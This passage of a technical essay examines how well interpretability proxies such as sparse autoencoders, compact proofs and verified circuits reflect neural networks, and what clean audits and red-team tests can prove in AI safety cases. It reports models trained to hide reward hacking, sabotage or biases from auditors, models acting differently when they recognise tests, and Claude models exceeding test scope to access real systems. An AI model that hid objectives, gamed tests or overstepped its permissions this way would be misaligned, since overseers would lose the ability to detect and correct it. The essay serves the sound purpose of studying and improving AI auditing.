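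The small autoencoder above reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly, and we can bound its error on a box that extends 0.1 in each direction from that point. At the corner (1.1, 0.1), feature c rises to 0.5 and the autoencoder returns (1.325, 0.4). The second entry is off by 0.3, so δ must be at least 0.3. Interval arithmetic puts c between 0 and 0.5 throughout the box. The second entry of the difference, h₂ − 0.8c, therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.1, and the first entry has tighter limits. This certifies δ = 0.5, although the true value is 0.3.

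Ladner and Althoff multiply the GPT-2 autoencoder's encoder, the slopes of its nonlinear step and its decoder into one 768-by-768 matrix. This cuts the work by a factor of 32, because the verifier does not have to track all 24,576 features separately, which would take far more memory and time. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

The GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1 had a certified average difference below 1. The model's own residual stream also showed differences of that size when the input changed, so the error can be as large as the effect of the rewording. For an autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama 3.2 1B, also at layer 1, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changed, and 0.187 and 1.935 when the whole sentence changed.

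The gap grew in later layers in all the models Ladner and Althoff tested. The lower bound rose along with the upper bound, so a loose verifier cannot fully explain the growth. They suggest that later layers perform more complex computations, which current replacements fail to capture. But δ is an absolute distance, so some of the growth may reflect larger activations in later layers.

### How much the leading features change

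Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of input. Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If ten of the 20 stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. These are the averages across layers for three levels of rewording:

| Model | Replacement | One word | All earlier content words | Whole sentence |
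|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
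| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% for one word and 95% for a whole sentence, but both figures come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the least stable of the nine replacements.

The table also overstates the effect of real rewordings. Each value comes from the worst point that an attack found in the box, and this box, like those around image activations, can contain points that no real input produces. The words were also chosen because they have many dictionary meanings. In one demonstration, four of the top eight features would have alerted a safety auditor to a harmful request, and an attack pushed all four out of the top eight. This result also came from a point in the box, and Ladner and Althoff did not show that any actual sentence produces it.

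A replacement can be faithful even when its active features change. Suppose a rewording moves the activations in the small example from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). This change in the activations switches the active feature from A to C, so the overlap is zero, yet the reconstruction is perfect at both points. Conversely, Ladner and Althoff note that a replacement whose active features never changed would have an overlap of 1 without reflecting the model at all. The overlap is therefore informative only alongside a bound on the difference.

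The model was not stable either. It changed its predicted next token on 21% of the one-word rewordings, so some of the change in features probably reflects a real change in the model. (A changed prediction need not be a mistake, since several next words may be about equally likely.)

### Retraining for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the verifier's computed set of possible errors. This lowered the certified bound by about 90%. They also report that the set's volume shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is the same roughly tenfold reduction in each of 768 dimensions.

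The median bound after retraining was still about 50, and for a quarter of the test sentences it was above 870. Retraining also made the reconstruction of unaltered sentences slightly worse. This matters when the inputs barely vary, as a separate test with boxes of fixed size shows:

| Allowed change per activation | Median bound, original | Median bound, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
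| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At the smallest size, retraining nearly tripled the bound. At the largest, both bounds are too loose to be useful.

The retrained autoencoder used about 14 features per input instead of 74, which Ladner and Althoff count as a gain in readability. But the labels describe the features before retraining, so someone would have to check them again.

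The guarantee for individual features remained weak. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value somewhere in the box. After retraining, an average of 5,569 features could still become active somewhere in the box, and only two or three of the original top 20 provably stayed there. The others may stay in the top 20 on every real rewording, but the method cannot prove it.

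The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Each box is built around activations observed at that layer, not derived from a proof about earlier layers. A proof for the whole model would require every possible output of one layer to fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff propose to fix this with larger boxes, tighter verification and retraining of the model itself. They add that even a faithful replacement may lack a feature for some unsafe concept, which would then go unnoticed.

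### Features from random networks and other seeds

A small reconstruction error does not show that the features reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using the same idea as the 2018 randomisation checks for saliency maps. They fitted autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. A language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature would be active.

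In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still responds consistently to each word, so an autoencoder can find easily described features, such as one for the word "percent". Features in the trained models did become more abstract in later layers, where they responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. A good score therefore means that the description fits the feature, but not that training produced it.

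*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the model. Autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values scored only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones when a probe used five features to detect a concept. An autoencoder whose decoder could change only slightly from its random initial values sometimes preserved the language model's predictions as well as a fully trained one, or better.

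Another check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using the same model and the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a counterpart in the second autoencoder. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller ones trained on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU were more stable than the newer TopK type. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

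Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, though they used a smaller autoencoder than Paulo and Belrose and a looser test that compared only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did.

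Removing the features that almost never returned when the autoencoder was retrained damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' descriptions also more often mentioned surface patterns, such as a fragment of a word. Different runs still placed these features in roughly the same region of the activation space, so they were not pure noise, but each run divided that region along different axes. Before basing a safety claim on a single feature, an engineer could retrain the autoencoder a few times and check that the feature returns.

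### Explanations that shorten a proof

The work so far tests whether a readable substitute matches the network. An explanation can also guide a proof about the network itself, which removes the need for a linking assumption. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

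The average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input, and four numbers was the longest feasible length.

Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 still gets 3.4/(3 + 3.4), or about 53%, of the attention.

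Parts of this account make the proof shorter. Attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, so an input with several smaller numbers behaves like a mixture of simpler ones. If the network gives the correct answer on certain inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be correct on the mixtures. Shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and use the worst case for that group. Replacing parts of the network with simple approximations, and allowing for the largest possible error, shortens the proof further.

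These are some of the 102 proof strategies they tried:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Use the cheapest error bounds for attention and for the path around it | 2 million | 28.3% |

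The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the bound falls quickly. The proofs in the last two rows need no less computation than the third at this size, partly because Gross and colleagues found no good shortcut for the copying step.

A wrong explanation cannot make such a proof false, because the proof assigns the most harmful value to every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation produces a weak bound instead, so the strength of the bound is a test of the explanation. Among proofs that approximated the attention scores by a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks whose scores followed one pattern closely.

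The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, because many cancel, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can explain why they cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem with attention scores, which are computed by multiplying several matrices. Approximating the finished product left a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof showed nothing about accuracy. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. If so, the problem would be worse in a language model with dozens of layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a proof.

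In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with three other methods, including sparse autoencoders, and judged compact proofs promising because they account for many of the qualities of a good explanation. They also described two research teams that explained the same algorithmic task with contradictory mechanisms. Researchers might choose between such explanations by turning them into compact proofs of similar length and comparing the bounds.

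### Circuits with a guarantee

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to find circuits, which they treat as subsets of the network's own neurons or filters. A circuit should reproduce the network's output when the rest are fixed at a value such as zero. The usual search removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use the verifier to check whether the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the network's on every input in a small region, by bounding the difference between the two outputs with another combined network.

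They tried both searches on small image networks, including one for a taxiing aircraft. "Held" is the share of sampled circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region:

| Network | Size, sampled | Held | Size, proved | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
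| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits hold in every case by construction and are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most of them failed on some input close to those used to find them.

Whether a circuit holds also depends on the values given to the removed parts. Circuits found by setting those parts to zeros or averages held in only 33% to 63% of cases when Hadad and colleagues let the parts take any value reachable on nearby inputs. A second version of their method proves that the circuit agrees with the full network for all those values.

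Researchers prefer small circuits, but a search that removes components one at a time can keep components that could be removed together. Suppose a network combines three components by exclusive or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. The first component equals x₂ and the other two both equal x₁, so those two cancel and the network outputs x₂. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions that guarantee this property, which require the circuit to agree with the full network across both the inputs and the values of the removed parts.

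A proved circuit is part of the network, so the proof needs no separate surrogate. However, the proof concerns only how closely the circuit's outputs match the network's. Several different circuits may pass the same test, so the proof does not establish which one the network relies on. The method is also limited by what the verifier can handle, which does not yet include large language models. The neurons in a circuit may be as hard to interpret as any others. Replacing them with interpretable features would bring back the reconstruction error, which the proof would then have to bound.

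## What it shows when an inspection finds nothing

Suppose a safety team searches a language model's replacement network for a mechanism that produces deception and finds none. The team would like to conclude that the model has no such mechanism. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The proxy can represent the mechanism.
2. Some of the inspected inputs would activate it.
3. The inspector would recognise it.
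4. The proxy matches the network closely enough on those inputs for the mechanism to show up.

If all four hold, the team would have found any such mechanism, so the model has none. If even one fails, the team could find nothing in a dangerous model too.

### How each premise can fail

A proxy can lack a concept that the model has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted an autoencoder with 34 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones often did not. They expect that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features, and only about 12 million of theirs worked. An attacker's secret trigger phrase could easily be that rare. The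 autoencoder's reconstruction may still contain the information, spread over several broader features, but an inspector looking for a single feature would miss it.

The second premise fails when a behaviour needs conditions that the inspection does not create. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An inspection without tasks like this could easily have missed whatever drives the behaviour.

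An inspector can also have the evidence and not see what it means. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. An autoencoder gave the agents a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

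The fourth premise tends to fail on unusual inputs, such as the harmful request in scrambled spelling that circuit tracing could not explain.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Fazl Barez and colleagues discuss the fourth premise in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their "proxy fidelity problem" is how to tell whether a proxy has learned the same mechanisms as the model or only reproduces its behaviour, which is a question about faithfulness in the terms used here. The proxy and the model may each contain circuits that the other lacks.

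When an inspection finds nothing, Barez and colleagues allow only a conclusion such as "we did not find the deception mechanism in the proxy model". They consider this far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical. They also want teams to state what they examined. For example, a team that examined only the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of each component's influence on the output) should report that it found no deception circuit among those components, rather than that none exists.

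One remedy they suggest is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's output changes as the proxy's does after the same swap. The tiny networks A and B from earlier, whose outputs always agree, show why this helps. At x = 1, the second hidden unit equals 2 and both networks output 3. Replacing that 2 with 4, the unit's value at x = 2, changes A's output to 5 but B's to 4.5, because the unit has a weight of 1 in A and 0.75 in B. Researchers can also train a proxy to respond to such swaps as the model does. However, they can only swap values that the proxy represents, so the test does not reveal a concept missing from the proxy.

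Barez and colleagues also propose looking for a theorem that limits how much the internal computations can differ, given how well the proxy reconstructs the model's activations. A and B show that good reconstruction cannot be enough on its own, so the theorem would need a further assumption about the proxy.

### What a clean result does to the odds

Since the premises are rarely certain, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw without ruling it out. The size of the drop depends mainly on the catch rate, the probability that the inspection flags a network that has the flaw. The false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a network without the flaw.

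Take 1,000 networks, of which 100 have the flaw, and an inspection with a 5% false alarm rate. It passes 855 of the 900 networks without the flaw. The rest depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Flawed networks that pass | Other networks that pass | Chance that a network that passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |

For a prior probability p, catch rate c and false alarm rate a, the general formula is

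P(flaw | clean result) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

If c equals a, the probability stays at p, because the inspection passes flawed networks as often as others.

The catch rate is roughly the probability that all four premises hold for a network with the flaw. If each has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the catch rate is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A clean result then lowers the risk only from 10% to 6.5%. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, the catch rate is at most 30%, which leaves a risk of at least 7.6%.

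*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), sums up part of the company's reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". By this arithmetic, the principle is correct whenever the catch rate exceeds the false alarm rate. But the evidence can be very weak, and judging its strength requires an estimate of the catch rate.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted flaws

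Nobody knows which real models have undiscovered flaws, so researchers plant flaws and see whether auditors find them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, earning a high training score in ways the developers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the catch rate, and all four teams investigated the same model.

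AI agents can repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools that found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the model with this objective while developing the agent, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

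*AuditBench* has many more targets, 56 models in all. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, with four training recipes for each behaviour. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

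With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained with penalties for confessing. Autoencoders helped little overall, although in one group of models they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8.

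The success rate depended heavily on the training recipe. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest recipe and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours. With a 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, a clean result at these catch rates would leave a risk of 5.4% for the easiest recipe and 8.3% for the hardest.

*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to guess. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless. Bowman, with the help of an automated auditing agent, identified all five correctly within two hours. With so few models, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a catch rate as low as 37% or a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The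 saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did. The agent alone found only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the flags were lost when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. But planted flaws could also be harder to find, since researchers trained the *AuditBench* models to hide their flaws and a natural flaw may not be hidden. The gap of 29 percentage points between recipes suggests that a catch rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may not apply to another, let alone to natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues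 recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, and a cautious team would also use the lowest catch rate it measured.

A natural flaw that has already been found can also be used to test an inspection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a batch of relevant transcripts, where Anthropic later found the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found all four known cases again and no others as severe.

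Catching all four cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a catch rate as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the larger scan, and known cases are probably easier to find than unknown ones.

### How a system card words an inspection of internals

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong user cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the developer's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence for a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts". Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but not connected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean that the readouts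 connect the state to a concrete choice or action.

By "absent from the readouts", Anthropic claims only that its tools did not display the state, much like the weaker conclusion that Barez and colleagues allow. A reader who shortens the phrase to "absent" assumes that the tools would have displayed the state if the model had it.

The card reports the share of transcripts with a score of at least 6. It defines evaluation awareness as internally treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. The share for evaluation awareness was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model may have recognised the test in some of the other 57%, because scores of 2 to 5 include awareness with no visible effect. Similarly, a low share for a state such as deception would not mean that the readouts showed no sign of it.

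A score of 6 or more stands for a stronger claim, that the state influenced what the model did. This claim requires the readouts to be faithful, and the best evidence for it would come from altering the state and seeing whether the model's choice changes. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) adds that a system card can be authoritative about the developer's own procedure without being independent evidence of how safe the model is compared with others.

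### Clean behavioural tests

A behavioural test runs the network itself, so it does not depend on what a proxy can represent or match. It still needs inputs that trigger the behaviour and a grader that recognises it. If the prompts are independent, a clean result also gives a numerical limit on how often the behaviour is likely to occur on prompts drawn the same way.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates such limits. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A million similar prompts could still produce almost 5,700 harmful answers. The number of prompts needed grows as harm becomes rarer:

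| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

Existing benchmarks can therefore give good evidence against common harms but very little against rare, catastrophic ones. Repetitive prompts weaken the evidence further. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much evidence as about 274 independent prompts.

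Kaur also points out that a clean benchmark result places no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the two. Kaur compared benchmark prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This difference is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

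Skilled testers who adapt their prompts can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur's analysis of their work uses the same catch and false alarm rates as above. Suppose a testing campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both groups, a clean result leaves that probability unchanged. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

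To measure a campaign's catch rate, testers need a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures find the capability in them.

### When two clean results add up

Suppose an internal inspection and a behavioural test each catch 60% of flawed networks and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If their errors are unrelated, 16% of flawed networks pass both, and two clean results lower a 10% risk of a flaw to 1.9%. If both miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms, the second clean result adds nothing, and the risk stays at 4.5%, where it was after the first.

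Both methods could miss the same flaw in a model that recognises tests. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. No combination of test results can then show more about the model's safety than that strategy does. If 30% of flawed models recognise every test and then behave exactly like safe ones, an initial 10% chance that a model is flawed never falls below about 3%, however many tests the model passes.

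Internal evidence could help with such models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used activations to detect "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests miss. But the readouts for Mythos 5.2 came from the audit's own transcripts. If a model recognises an audit and therefore never starts to deceive, the mechanism behind the deception may stay inactive and leave no trace in the model's behaviour or activations.

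The two kinds of evidence are more independent if the internal inspection uses other inputs, such as records of ordinary use. Evidence from the training data doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. Anthropic found that searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to uncovering the hidden objective from 2025.

Independence also matters for Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the current models' training processes, and their alignment assessment. It judges that each of these makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" requires that they do not all fail for the same reason. If similar audits supplied much of the experience with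 earlier models, a blind spot in those audits would weaken both that evidence and the current assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Researchers can estimate the overlap by running both methods on the same planted flaws and counting those that both miss. *AuditBench* illustrates how much methods can differ. An agent with summaries from an automated red-teaming tool detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for an agent with chat alone. It detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agent. The summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, partly because it followed up the tool's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. Auditors may therefore learn more by running the two methods separately and combining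 the findings.

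## Which claims a proxy result can support in a safety case

In fields such as rail and nuclear power, engineers justify deploying a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For a neural network, a proxy result can be part of that evidence, but whether it is enough depends on how the engineers word the claim.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

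*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car detects stop signs in time to stop". Evidence is a test result, a proof or some other record that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

The argument in a safety case should state the linking assumption between the proxy and the network, which is easy to leave out. For example, the evidence may be a proof that a surrogate never commands an acceleration above 2 m/s², while the claim is that the network never does. The two statements are so similar that a reader may not notice that the argument also has to assume the network never commands a higher acceleration than the surrogate.

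### What the standards require

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a six-stage method for building the safety case for a learned component. Engineers start with the safety requirements of the whole system, turn them into requirements on the network, and then cover data, training, verification and deployment. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system.

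AMLAS accepts testing, formal proof or both for verification. A team that uses a proof must also justify that the property it proved captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the formal model it analysed is "sufficiently representative of the behaviour of the learnt model". The second point is a linking assumption. Hawkins and colleagues require an argument for it but do not develop one, so a team that verifies a surrogate has to supply its own.

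They also suggest having people evaluate whether a component is interpretable. Their example is a system that produces a map of the retina while diagnosing eye disease. Testers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses. This would test whether clinicians can read the maps, but not whether the diagnoses follow from them.

For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI. AI applications vary too much for detailed common requirements, so the document sets out principles for an argument specific to each project.

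*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". The second requirement is hard to meet with inspections that find nothing unintended. If a safety requirement holds for only part of the input space, the engineers must report this to the people responsible for the rest of the vehicle.

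Hawkins's example of a stop-sign detector shows that even ordinary testing relies on proxies. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, avoid false detections and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The team replaces these three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines all three kinds of error, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies the original requirements. The team also tests with artificial haze in place of fog, and the chosen model maintains its score up to a haze level of 0.5. To claim that the car recognises stop signs in fog, the team would also have to say what density of real fog that level represents.

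The requirement on false detections is ambiguously worded. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Presumably this means it must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but it could be read literally as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about the inside of a model with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal:

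| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur together with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
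| Counterfactual | For one jailbreak that worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change works on other prompts |

An association between the activations and the refusal does not show how changing the activations would affect the refusal, because something else may cause both. For example, an earlier layer might detect danger, trigger the refusal by one route and affect the measured activations by another.

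Intervention experiments usually measure an average effect over many prompts, which can hide the effect on individual prompts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and 90 after an engineer alters its activations. The change could have added 30 refusals and removed none, or added 40 and removed 10, in which case the model now answers ten harmful prompts it used to refuse.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, because an engineer can rerun a stored prompt with altered activations and see whether the model refuses, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed during the change and to show that the altered activations represent the intended concept. For example,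 a direction that makes a model more honest when added to its activations may represent several other things besides honesty.

A successful intervention does not show that a component is necessary. Even if altering a group of components is enough to change a behaviour, other components may be able to produce the same behaviour. For example, if the behaviour is refusal, the evidence supports calling the group "a circuit for refusal" but not "the circuit for refusal".

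Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often the wording was stronger than the evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, which they attribute to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, although some researchers use it to mean only that a probe can predict the concept. That convention is a weaker defence in a safety case, whose readers may not know it.

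### Which explanations fit which safety task

In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between explanation methods and the evidence that safety standards require for self-driving cars. All four authors work for NVIDIA, which supplied the dataset and driving model for their experiment. They state that their scoring does not depend on any NVIDIA product.

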